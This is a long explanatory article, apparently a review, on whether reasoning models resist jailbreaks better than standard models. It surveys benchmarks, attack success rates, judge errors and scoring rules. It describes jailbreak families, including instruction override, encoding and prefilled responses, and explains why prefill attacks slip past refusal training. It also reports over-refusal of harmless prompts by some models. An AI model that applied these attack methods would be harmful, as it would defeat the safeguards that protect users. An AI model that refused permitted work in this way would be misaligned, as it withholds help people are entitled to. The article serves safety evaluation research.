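# Do reasoning models resist jailbreaks better than standard language models?

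## What is compared and how jailbreak resistance is measured

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model help with a request it was trained to refuse. Many developers now sell both standard models, which answer directly, and reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer.

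Researchers disagree about whether a reasoning trace makes a model harder to jailbreak. Some report that reasoning models recognize and refuse harmful requests that standard models comply with, and others report the reverse. The models differ, but the studies also often use the same term for different measurements.

### How the two kinds of model are made

Both kinds of model start with pretraining, in which a network is trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given but does not consistently answer or refuse questions.

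In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Refusals come mostly from these two stages, because developers include harmful requests in the data and train the model to refuse them.

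Reasoning models usually owe their long traces to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this method as reinforcement learning in which a fixed, rule-based verifier replaces the learned reward model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a particularly bare version. They took the DeepSeek-V3 base model, gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt earned credit relative to the rest of its group:

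credit = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 (leaving aside the formatting reward) and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, including their reasoning traces. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on what the trace contains.

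Under this regime the traces grew longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also began to show self-reflection, in which the model checks, questions or reverses its own earlier steps. In one example from Guo and colleagues, an algebra problem about the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and arrives at a fourth-degree equation. Then it breaks off with "Wait, wait" and works through the original equation again step by step, a move nobody had written into the training data for it to copy.

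That experimental model was called R1-Zero. The main release, DeepSeek-R1, went through several more training stages, the last of which rewarded helpfulness and safety as well as correctness. The safety reward came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and this reward model graded the reasoning trace as well as the answer. These preference rewards were used only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because the team found that longer exposure could lead the model to exploit the reward model. The amount of safety training can therefore vary widely between reasoning models.

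Distillation is a cheaper way to make a reasoning model. A developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, usually its reasoning traces. DeepSeek turned existing Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models by training them on outputs from R1. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and whether the smaller model still refuses harmful requests afterward depends on what the new data contains.

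The clearest comparison of reasoning and standard models comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which published every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Think model, which writes a reasoning trace, both built from the same base model. Both had supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so reinforcement learning alone does not distinguish a reasoning model from a standard one. The two differ in their training data, since the Think model learned from long worked traces, while the Instruct model's preference data favoured concise replies. Other developers build hybrid models, in which one set of weights can answer with thinking on or off.

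### Kinds of jailbreak

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a jailbreak as a transformation. The attacker starts from a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse and rewrites it into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original. There is no agreed way to divide up the methods. Xu and colleagues use seven types, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven rather different families, and other schemes are finer. Six kinds recur in the studies of reasoning models:

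- Role-play asks the model to answer as a character, or inside a story, where the usual rules supposedly do not apply.
- Instruction override adds text that claims to cancel or outrank the model's safety rules.
- Automated search uses a program, often a second language model, to generate and refine prompts until one works.
- Encoding hides the request in a cipher, an unusual format or a less common language.
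- Multi-turn pressure spreads the request over a conversation, so that each step looks small.
- A prefilled response puts text at the start of the model's own turn, and the model continues from there.

The last kind, prefilling, needs more access than the others. Ordinary chat windows do not let users write the opening of the model's reply, but some programming interfaces do, and attackers can also do it with any open-weight model they run themselves. Xu and colleagues leave prefilling out of their tests because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour.

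The mix of attacks in a test strongly affects the result. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while the rates for encoding, direct override and small changes to the wording were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. A test that used mostly role-play would make the same models look more than twice as vulnerable as one that used mostly encoding attacks.

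### Attack success rate and the judge

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that draw a response judged unsafe:

ASR = unsafe responses / harmful prompts × 100%

If a tester sends 200 harmful prompts and 30 of the responses are unsafe, the ASR is 15%. Lower is safer.

Many papers use the term even when the prompts are plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. The figure then reflects how often a model refuses open requests rather than how well it resists attack. Maple and colleagues separate the two by sending each request twice, once plainly and once in a jailbreak. If the model in the example gives unsafe responses to 10 of the 200 plain requests, its baseline is 5%, and the jailbreaks account for the other 10 percentage points.

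Studies also differ in what they count as unsafe. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the attack success rates that the inventors of attacks had published, which they attributed partly to differing definitions of success. Some researchers count an attack as successful if the model does not explicitly refuse, others only if it makes a substantive attempt at the task, and others only if the response achieves the harmful purpose. For reasoning models, some studies also count a response as unsafe if the reasoning trace contains harmful material, even when the final answer refuses.

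Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of responses, so a judge labels them. The judge is usually another language model, either a general one or one trained for safety classification. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) used a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard and found that it labeled reasoning traces inconsistently. When they repeatedly gave it a trace in which the model had refused to help spread fake news, it labeled the trace safe about 80% of the time, controversial about 10% and unsafe about 10%. They therefore used the majority label from nine votes. Voting reduces random variation, but it cannot correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

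Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found that it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. These rates cannot hold across their whole benchmark. A judge with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses as unsafe, but they reported unsafe rates of 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The judge's error must therefore depend heavily on which responses it grades. If it erred equally on reasoning and standard models, a difference between them would be harder to detect. But reasoning models write longer and differently structured text, and a judge that errs more often on such text could create or hide a difference between the two kinds of model.

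### The benchmarks

Six prompt collections come up repeatedly. The sizes below are for the versions Li and colleagues used, except for AILuminate, whose size comes from Maple and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Contents | Jailbreaks built into the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful instructions | None |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful prompts in 7 categories, with a standard subset of 200 | None in the standard subset |
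| StrongREJECT | 11,573 harmful prompts | 36 methods |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,236 harmful prompts covering 44 kinds of behaviour | 20 methods |
| XSTest | 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones | None |
| AILuminate | More than 24,000 prompts per language in 12 hazard categories, half or so of them public | None; the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark adds them |

A good AdvBench score is weak evidence of jailbreak resistance unless the tester has added jailbreaks to the prompts. StrongREJECT includes a scoring method that grades how specific and convincing a response is, because a model that doesn't refuse may still produce nothing useful to an attacker.

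XSTest measures over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A low ASR alone doesn't show whether a model recognises harm or just refuses readily, since a model that refused everything would be useless but have an ASR of zero. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a distilled R1 model declined a question about Harry Potter's criminal history as though it concerned a real person's records. Of the five models tested in the paper, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was the safest on all four sets of harmful requests, but it also refused the most harmless prompts (7.2%, compared with 2.0% for DeepSeek-V3).

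### Two questions that studies often merge

Someone choosing a model wants to know whether those sold as reasoning models are safer than standard ones, while someone designing a model wants to know whether reasoning makes it safer. These questions can have opposite answers. Suppose a standard model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, and a hybrid model from a more careful developer has an ASR of 5% with thinking off and 8% with thinking on. The hybrid is safer than the standard model even with thinking on, but thinking makes it more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

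Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, point out that released models can differ in training data, size, objectives and the settings under which they run, and that any of these differences can change the attack success rate (ASR). They compared the Instruct and Think models in the Olmo 3 family, but do not attribute the difference to reasoning because the two models had different data and objectives. In the Qwen3 family, they switched thinking on and off in the same weights. By contrast, Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, lists Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking as two models but attributes the gap between them to switching thinking on.

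Intuitively, reasoning should help with a weakness of standard models. Earlier work cited by Latif and colleagues found that these models' safety training tends to act on the first few tokens of a response, so a jailbreak that gets the model past its opening words has mostly succeeded. A reasoning model has hundreds of tokens in which to work out the purpose of a disguised request before answering. It has also learned from mathematics to stop and backtrack when its work looks wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that self-reflection can move a model from a harmful line of thought, through a neutral pause, to a refusal. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall and apply written safety rules in its trace, is based on the same hope that reasoning will make models safer.

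One argument that reasoning models resist jailbreaks less well is that reinforcement learning rewarded them for solving problems. Such a model may treat a harmful request as another problem and use its extra tokens to plan an answer or to reason that the request is legitimate. Latif and colleagues consider a tension between completing the task and refusing it plausible, but say they have not identified it as the cause in their models. Greater ability can also hurt when the model must decode the attack. Maple and colleagues describe a threshold for such attacks: a weak model misreads the prompt and answers harmlessly, while a stronger one understands it and complies unless its safety training covered that form. When a strong reasoning model fails, the failure may also be worse. On requests where both a reasoning model and its standard counterpart gave unsafe answers, Zhou and colleagues found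 that automated graders generally rated the reasoning model's answers as more useful to the person asking. ASR misses this difference because it counts each unsafe answer as one failure.

Both accounts are plausible, and they may both be true of different models. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 models refused when their reasoning traces mentioned safety and labeled the request unsafe. The models did not refuse when the traces never mentioned safety or labeled the request acceptable. If this account is right, the dispute is about how often a model's trace addresses safety and how often it then reaches the right conclusion, both of which training can change.

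### What each study design can answer

Surveys of many released models help buyers compare jailbreak resistance across a wide range of developers and sizes. They reveal little about the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models in them differ from the standard ones in many other ways. Comparing a reasoning model with a standard model from the same family removes some of those differences. The two share a developer and often a base model, but their later training still differs, so a gap in resistance shows the effect of the whole training recipe.

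The most direct test of whether reasoning makes a hybrid model safer is to switch its thinking on and off, because the weights stay the same. The result may not apply to standard models, though, because a hybrid model with thinking off was still trained for both modes. Experiments that lengthen or shorten the thinking test only whether more reasoning helps a model that already reasons.

Researchers can train a model to add or remove safety reasoning and test it before and after. These experiments can show that a particular kind of reasoning causes a change in attack success rate (ASR), at least for the models and data tested. Analyzing reasoning traces can suggest how a model comes to refuse a request, but it is weak evidence by itself that the reasoning caused the refusal, because the requests that trigger a safety check in the trace may be the ones the model would have refused anyway.

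Tests of deployed systems are the most relevant to buyers because they come closest to what users encounter. They measure the model together with any filters the company has added, which can make a large difference. Guo and colleagues rated DeepSeek-R1's safety as moderate when the model ran alone and superior when it ran with the company's risk-control system.

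## A survey of 32 open models

In January 2026, Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Huawei ranked 32 open-weight models by how well they hold up against harmful requests and attacks. Reasoning models took the first three places. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B ranked safest, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. (The number before the first "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.) The team wrote that this result "substantiates the significant advantage" of reasoning and self-reflection for safety.

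The ranking supports that conclusion less than it seems to. Other reasoning models finished near the bottom, a standard model finished in the top five, and in several comparisons between closely related models, the reasoning model was easier to attack. The ranking also depends on a scoring rule that gives most of the weight to prefilled responses, the only kind of attack that thinking helped against fairly consistently.

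### Models, prompts and settings

The models come from 13 families, range from 3 to 235 billion parameters, and came out between September 2023 and December 2025. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Models | What they allow a reader to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 8, including Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Families and sizes |
| Twins with one base model | 6: an Instruct and a reasoning version each of Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-30B-2507 | Two kinds of later training |
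| Distilled models | 5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, plus 5 that stand in for their starting points | Before and after distillation |
| Hybrid models | 10: two GPT-OSS, five Qwen3, GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS-36B and openPangu-7B | Thinking on and thinking off |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B each belong to two groups, so the counts add up to 34.

The survey used 21,979 prompts from AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT supplied its 56 jailbreak techniques and about 95% of its prompts.

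Each model answered every prompt in five settings. One setting used the prompt as it stood. In the other four, the team added text encouraging the model to go along with the request. This text came in a milder and a stronger version, and it went either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's own turn, as a prefilled response. Hybrid models went through all five settings twice, once in each thinking mode. One response per prompt per setting gives

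(22 single-mode models + 10 hybrid models × 2 modes) × 5 settings × 21,979 prompts ≈ 4.6 million

which matches the 4.6 million calls that Li and colleagues report. The attack success rates therefore seem to reflect a single try at each prompt. An attacker who can try again would do better.

The team kept each model's default sampling settings, so randomness differed between models. The temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, was 0.6 for Qwen3-Next-Thinking, 0.7 for its Instruct counterpart and 1.1 for Seed-OSS. The effect of this difference is probably small compared with the others in this section.

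The judge was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 1.19 million examples and labeled much of the data with other Qwen models, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The training data included outputs from several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions, so the judge had already been trained on reasoning traces. The judge can also label a response "controversial", and counting those responses as unsafe raises the measured rate of unsafe responses.

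Fourteen of the 32 models come from the same developer as the judge. If the judge and the Qwen models learned similar standards for what is harmful, the judge may overrate those models' safety. That would not explain why GPT-OSS finished ahead of them. Li and colleagues noticed a different problem, which is that reasoning traces were labeled inconsistently. The survey treats a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer is unsafe, so reasoning models score worse when the judge wrongly flags a trace that ends in a refusal.

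### What the ranking score measures

For each model and each collection of prompts, the team took the highest attack success rate (ASR) in any setting. They then averaged these five worst results:

ranking score = (worst ASR on AdvBench + worst on XSTest + worst on HarmBench + worst on SORRY-Bench + worst on StrongREJECT) / 5

Standard models and models that always reason each have five settings per collection. A hybrid model has ten, and its score uses the worst result among them. Extra settings can make the worst result worse but never better, so this rule puts hybrid models at a disadvantage.

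A prefilled response usually produces the highest ASR. Averaged over the survey, encouraging text at the end of the user's prompt raised the ASR by 5.0 percentage points with thinking off and 3.1 with thinking on. The same text as a prefilled response raised it by 41.0 points with thinking off and 33.6 with thinking on. Li and colleagues report that the stronger prefilled text with thinking off consistently produced the highest rates. A hybrid model's place in the ranking therefore depends mostly on how well it resists strong prefilled text when thinking is off.

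With thinking off and no added text, GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly safe on AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench. The stronger prefilled text raised its ASR on those collections to between 15.5% and 30.8%. With thinking on, the rates for the two GPT-OSS models under this attack were 9.5 to 29.7 percentage points lower. The ranking score ignores that improvement because it keeps only the worst result. If a model had nine rates of 0% and one of 30.8% on a collection, the collection would add 30.8% to the average, while the mean of the ten rates would add about 3%.

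GPT-OSS has no thinking-off mode. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists three reasoning levels (low, medium and high), so the Huawei team had to force the models to start answering without a reasoning trace. Even then, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reasoned inside its answer and ended up refusing. The thinking-off setting probably decides GPT-OSS's score, and although OpenAI never offered it, anyone who downloads the weights can impose it.

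The type of attack can also change how models rank. The team broke down the SORRY-Bench results for nine models with thinking on. With the stronger text at the end of the prompt, Qwen3-30B-Thinking-2507 had a lower ASR (3.03%) than Qwen3-Next-Thinking (7.52%). With the same text as a prefilled response, Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lower ASR (12.36%, compared with 16.61%). Seed-OSS is a more extreme case. With no added text, its ASR of 13.86% was lower than that of the three Qwen3 hybrids for which the team gives figures. With strong prefilled text, it rose to 44.78%, the highest of the nine. In Seed-OSS's worst case in the survey, a prefilled response raised its ASR from 0.6% to 96.3%.

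The averaging also counts each collection equally, although HarmBench contributes 200 prompts and StrongREJECT 11,573, so one HarmBench prompt has about 58 times the weight of one StrongREJECT prompt. Three fifths of the score comes from three collections without built-in jailbreaks. Because only the result from the worst setting counts, these collections mostly measure resistance to prefilled text.

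Worst-case scoring is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model's weights, since an attacker can then choose the weakest setting. It is a poor way to find out whether reasoning helps, because it discards most of the comparisons that could answer that question.

Li and colleagues think that prefilled responses work so well because of where they sit. A model's chat format puts marker tokens between the user's prompt and the reply, and safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests that come before those markers. It does not normally teach the model to check text that appears to be its own. They add a simplified argument about attention, the mechanism that decides how much each earlier token influences the next one. They treat the result as a weighted sum:

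output = a₁ × user's request + a₂ × added text + a₃ × marker tokens

They then assume that almost all the weight falls on the most recent tokens. If the added text ends the user's prompt, the markers come after it and dominate the sum, whereas a prefilled response comes after the markers and dominates instead. The team calls this a proof, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which they say holds in many models and layers but not all.

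If the argument is right, a reasoning trace might help by putting more text between the prefill and the answer, even if the trace contains no reflection. The survey has no setting that separates the effect of added length from the effect of reflection.

### Thinking on, thinking off

The ten hybrid models provide the survey's most direct evidence about reasoning, since each uses the same weights with thinking on and off. With no added text, thinking tended to make them less safe on AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

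Under the 56 jailbreak techniques the models split. Li and colleagues found that thinking helped the two GPT-OSS models, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air, and that it hurt openPangu and the Qwen3 models. They give exact SORRY-Bench rates for six of the ten:

| Model | ASR with thinking on | ASR with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.29% | 5.90% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 13.86% | 13.71% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.27% | 15.75% |
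| Qwen3-8B | 17.01% | 9.70% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.09% | 7.21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.26% | 7.69% |

The safety gains from thinking were much smaller than the losses. Thinking tripled Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate, while it lowered GLM-4.5-Air's by about 1.5 points and GPT-OSS-20B's by 0.6, and didn't lower Seed-OSS's on this collection. With 9,236 prompts, the differences for GPT-OSS-20B and Seed-OSS could be sampling noise. Some of the Qwen3 gap comes from counting unsafe reasoning traces, which these models don't write with thinking off, but the answers alone were also worse, and 13.88% of Qwen3-32B's were unsafe with thinking on.

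Adding text to the end of the prompt changed this pattern little. The rate was sometimes lower with the added text. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, it fell from 23.26% to 6.21% under the stronger version.

Thinking helped against prefilled responses, lowering the highest rates for most models and most collections. Across all the models in the survey, the average rate under the stronger prefilled text was 6.1 points lower with thinking on. That difference is hard to interpret because some models always think and others never do, so the two averages cover different sets of models. The GPT-OSS result is better evidence, since the weights stayed the same and the improvement was larger. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) also reports that GPT-OSS's resistance to prefilled text depends heavily on its reasoning stage.

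Thinking is still a weak defence in absolute terms, though. Seven of the nine models in the SORRY-Bench breakdown had rates between 35% and 45% with thinking on and strong prefilled text.

### Twins from one base model

Each of the three pairs of twins consists of a reasoning model and a standard model that began as the same network. In Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-2507, as in the Qwen3 hybrids, the reasoning twin was more vulnerable with no added text but less vulnerable to strong prefilled responses. In Ministral-3-14B, the standard twin was safer throughout, a pattern that Li and colleagues did not see in any of the other twelve families. They conclude that reasoning models made this way are generally more vulnerable than their standard twins to jailbreaks and to encouraging text in the prompt.

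This complicates the headline finding, because Qwen3-Next-Thinking, the second-safest model in the ranking, is one of these twins. If users can only type prompts, the Instruct version is probably safer, judging by the team's general finding. The reasoning version ranks high because of its results in the prefilled setting. Unlike the Qwen3 hybrids, it also has no thinking-off mode that could lower its score under the scoring rule.

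There are only three pairs, and two come from one developer. The models in each pair also had different later training, so the gap could come from the training data as easily as from reasoning. But that objection is stronger for the ranking, where the models don't even share a base.

### What distillation did

On AdvBench, with encouraging text at the end of the prompt, ASR rose from 7.7% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to 58.9% for the 70B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This was the largest drop in safety that the team attributes to training. Li and colleagues generalize from results like this to a "systematic degradation" of safety when developers distill reasoning into a model without also protecting its ability to refuse harmful requests.

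The way the distilled models were trained makes that plausible. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training set of about 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were reasoning problems and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. The distilled models received only supervised fine-tuning on this set, so they learned to write reasoning traces like R1's without going through the final training stage that rewarded R1 for safe responses.

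But the pairs in the survey are not clean before-and-after comparisons. The survey compares DeepSeek's 70B model with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek built it from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The survey pairs the newest distilled model with the finished Qwen3-8B, which had already gone through its own reasoning and safety training. The distilled model started from Qwen3 8B Base, according to LM Studio's *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025), a download page that quotes DeepSeek. The other three distilled models started from Qwen2.5 models without instruction tuning, which presumably had little refusal training to lose.

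The Llama pair is therefore the only one that provides much evidence of how distillation affects a model that has already learned to refuse. The difference between Llama 3.1 and 3.3 is probably too small to explain a 51-point gap, but the survey includes no test of Llama 3.3 to check this.

The results for the other pairs are mixed. With text added at the end of the prompt, distillation was associated with better resistance for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, but with negligible improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. On SORRY-Bench, the distilled 8B model was much safer than Qwen3-8B, its supposed starting point, under ordinary jailbreaks with thinking on and no added text (9.04% against 17.01%). Under strong prefilled text, the two were about the same (38.11% and 36.73%). Calling the harm from distillation "systematic" therefore seems too strong, although distillation can clearly weaken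 a model's resistance a great deal.

### Does reasoning explain who came first?

If reasoning were mainly why the top three models are safe, reasoning models should generally rank above standard ones. The top three should also become less safe when they stop reasoning, and they shouldn't differ from the rest in other ways that could produce the same lead.

Reasoning models do not generally rank above standard ones. The three weakest families were Mistral, which is standard, and two reasoning families, Seed-OSS and the R1-distilled models. Seed-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air and Huawei's own openPangu all finished below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a standard model more than a year older. Gemma-3-27B, another standard model, finished in the top five. The scoring rule may explain part of this, because it penalizes hybrid models for what they do with thinking off. It doesn't explain the distilled models' low rank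 or the high rank of Gemma, which did well in the prefilled settings without a reasoning trace to help it.

Even among models that were all thinking, the rates on SORRY-Bench under strong prefilled text range from 12.36% for Qwen3-Next to 44.78% for Seed-OSS. A spread this wide suggests that writing a trace is not enough to protect a model.

The effect of making the leading models answer directly, without reasoning, depends on the attack. GPT-OSS loses much of its resistance to prefilled text, which is evidence that reasoning contributes to its safety there. Under ordinary jailbreaks, GPT-OSS-20B hardly changes. Its ASR was below 6% in both modes, lower than that of any other model in the table of hybrid models above in either mode, and Li and colleagues call it the safest model in both. Because it keeps its lead when answering directly, that lead must come at least partly from something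 other than reasoning. Some reasoning still leaked into the direct answers, so it is uncertain how much of the lead comes from other factors.

There are many possible explanations. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on biological weapons, out of the pretraining data for GPT-OSS. It then used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse a wide range of requests and withstand jailbreaks. An example trace from Li and colleagues shows the effect. When prefilled text pushes GPT-OSS-20B toward writing a defamatory fake review, the model immediately considers OpenAI's policy, concludes that it forbids the request, and refuses. In a similar example, Qwen3-14B spends several sentences working on a dangerous request before it changes course, and refuses only in its answer. Both models reason, but they learned to reason about different things.

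The evidence does fit a weaker claim, that reasoning helps when a developer has trained the model to use it for safety. The survey can't establish this claim either, because it can't separate the effects of OpenAI's data, filtering and training. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests don't help much, because they compare GPT-OSS with o4-mini, which is also an OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-OSS gave a safe response to between 96.0% and 99.3% of the jailbroken prompts, depending on the model and the type of harm, about the same as o4-mini. Similar results would be expected whether the cause is reasoning or the developer.

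Two Qwen models of the same size show the same thing. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B as a hybrid in April 2025 and a reasoning-only version, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, in July. With thinking on in both and the stronger text at the end of the prompt, the SORRY-Bench rate was 18.22% for the April model and 3.03% for the July one. With prefilled text, the rates were 35.55% and 16.61%. The July model was far safer, and adding reasoning can't explain the improvement because the April model was already reasoning. Dropping the non-thinking mode may have helped, and Li and colleagues suggest that the Qwen team had started working harder on safety. Standard models improved too. Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, from December 2025, had a score up to 38.1% lower than Mistral-7B-Instruct from September 2023.

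The team is more careful about another feature the three models share, a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token. It does not credit this design with their safety, because the models' safety data, training methods and safety effort "are not directly comparable". This caution is justified, and it applies equally to reasoning. The top three models share both features, so the ranking can't show which one matters, or whether either does. Size is not a better explanation, since larger models were more vulnerable in most of the families.

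Elsewhere, the paper comes close to accepting this. It interprets the gaps between model families as a sign of how much each developer has invested in safety research, and it says that the summary ranking makes it hard to see what thinking modes contribute. Its detailed finding is that reasoning protects against prefilled responses, while the effect of reasoning on prompt attacks varies by model and dataset. That finding describes the data much better than the sentence in the abstract does.

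The ranking may also depend on which attacks the team left out. They did not test attacks tailored to a particular model or spread over several turns, because they wanted to compare factors that affect safety rather than find the highest possible ASR. Role-play, instruction override and automated search worked best against the eight models they examined in detail, whether or not the models reasoned. Among the leaders, encoding attacks multiplied Qwen3-Next-Thinking's ASR by 4.3, and combinations of encoding with other techniques multiplied GPT-OSS-20B's by 4.8 with thinking on. This fits the threshold Maple and colleagues described, where a model has to be capable enough to decode a request before it can comply. More attacks of this kind could reorder the top three or put a less capable model above them.

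## How scoring choices change the comparison

Li and colleagues counted a reasoning model's response as unsafe if either its trace or its answer was unsafe. They split the SORRY-Bench results into traces and answers for four hybrid models. In those models, most of the average gap between thinking on and thinking off comes from counting traces. With traces counted, the models gave unsafe responses to 16.3% of prompts with thinking on and 9.3% with it off. Counting only answers lowers the first figure to 10.8% and leaves the second unchanged.

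A study's choice of judge, how it treats missing answers and how many tries it allows per prompt can all change how reasoning models compare with standard ones.

### Three scoring rules

Latif and colleagues define three rules. Let J(text) be 1 if the judge finds substantive help with the harmful request in the text, and 0 if it doesn't. Let a be 1 if the model reached a final answer, and 0 if it didn't. Each rule then gives a response a score of 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe):

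answer-only scoring = J(answer)

trace-inclusive scoring = max{J(trace), a × J(answer)}

whole-response scoring = J(trace and answer read together)

Suppose a model drafts half of a scam email in its reasoning trace and then declines to write it. Answer-only scoring gives the response 0 (safe), while trace-inclusive scoring gives it 1 (unsafe) because it takes the higher of the trace and answer scores. Under whole-response scoring, the result depends on how the judge weighs the draft against the refusal. Latif and colleagues told their judge to mark a response unsafe if it contained usable harmful content anywhere.

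The judge sometimes flagged an answer but passed the whole response that contained it. In one test, this happened with 41 of 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Weibo. Overall, the judge flagged 262 answers when it read them alone but only 247 whole responses. Part of the reason may be that the judge was given at most 6,000 characters of any text (the first 4,000 and the last 2,000), which could leave out part of the answer when the reasoning trace was long.

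The rules also use different denominators. Answer-only rates are shares of the responses that contain an answer, while the other two are shares of all responses. This difference matters a great deal when a model often fails to finish.

### When an unsafe trace matters

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its trace. Instructions in the trace are as useful to an attacker as instructions in the answer, even if the model then refuses. Scoring the trace as well as the answer is therefore the right way to measure what such a user can get.

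Companies that sell access to their models usually hide the raw trace. The user then receives only the answer, so answer-only scoring is closer to the actual harm. It is also the only option for outside testers, who can't see the trace either. A study that counts traces for open reasoning models but only answers for commercial ones is therefore scoring the two groups on different outputs.

If every response has a final answer, scoring the reasoning trace as well as the answer can raise a model's attack success rate but cannot lower it, because harmful content in either one counts as a failure. This is a fair way to measure how much harmful text a model produces, but it is misleading as a test of whether reasoning leads the model to a worse decision about the request.

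### The survey under two rules

The four hybrid models in Li and colleagues' breakdown show how much the rule matters. These are rates on SORRY-Bench with no added encouraging text:

| Model | Thinking on: trace or answer unsafe | Thinking on: answer unsafe | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.63% | 11.48% | 8.79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.88% | 13.30% | 7.03% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.43% | 9.25% | 6.47% |
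| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.31% | 9.12% | 14.92% |
| Average | 16.31% | 10.79% | 9.30% |

Another version of the paper gives rates up to two percentage points higher, such as 23.26% for Qwen3-32B with traces counted, but the pattern is the same.

Counting traces, thinking adds 7.0 points to the average. On answers alone it adds 1.5. The rest comes from responses in which only the trace was unsafe. Traces were unsafe 10.93% of the time on average, so the share of responses in which both parts were unsafe is about

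10.93% + 10.79% − 16.31% = 5.41%

About half of the unsafe traces ended in a safe answer. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that the models sometimes work through something harmful before refusing, whereas with thinking off they tend to refuse at once. But about half of the unsafe answers followed a trace that the judge had rated safe, so a developer monitoring only the traces would have missed them.

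The average gap of 1.5 points combines opposite effects and describes none of the four models. When only answers were scored, thinking made all three Qwen3 models less safe, most of all Qwen3-32B, whose rate rose from 7.0% to 13.3%. It made GLM-4.5-Air safer, lowering its rate from 14.9% to 9.1%, and that model was still safer with thinking on when traces were scored too. The overall result depends on which models are in the sample. Without GLM-4.5-Air, the average answer-only gap would be 3.9 points.

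The scoring rule can also change how reasoning models rank against each other. When Li and colleagues put strong encouraging text at the start of the trace, openPangu-7B had the fourth-lowest rate of nine models when traces counted (36.2%) but the highest when only answers counted (22.9%). The average over the nine models fell from 32.5% to 16.6% when only answers counted. It is not surprising that the traces did worse than the answers, since the attacker had written their openings. But someone who can prefill an open-weight model's trace can usually read it too, so the rate that includes traces is the relevant one for that person.

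### Errors that differ between models

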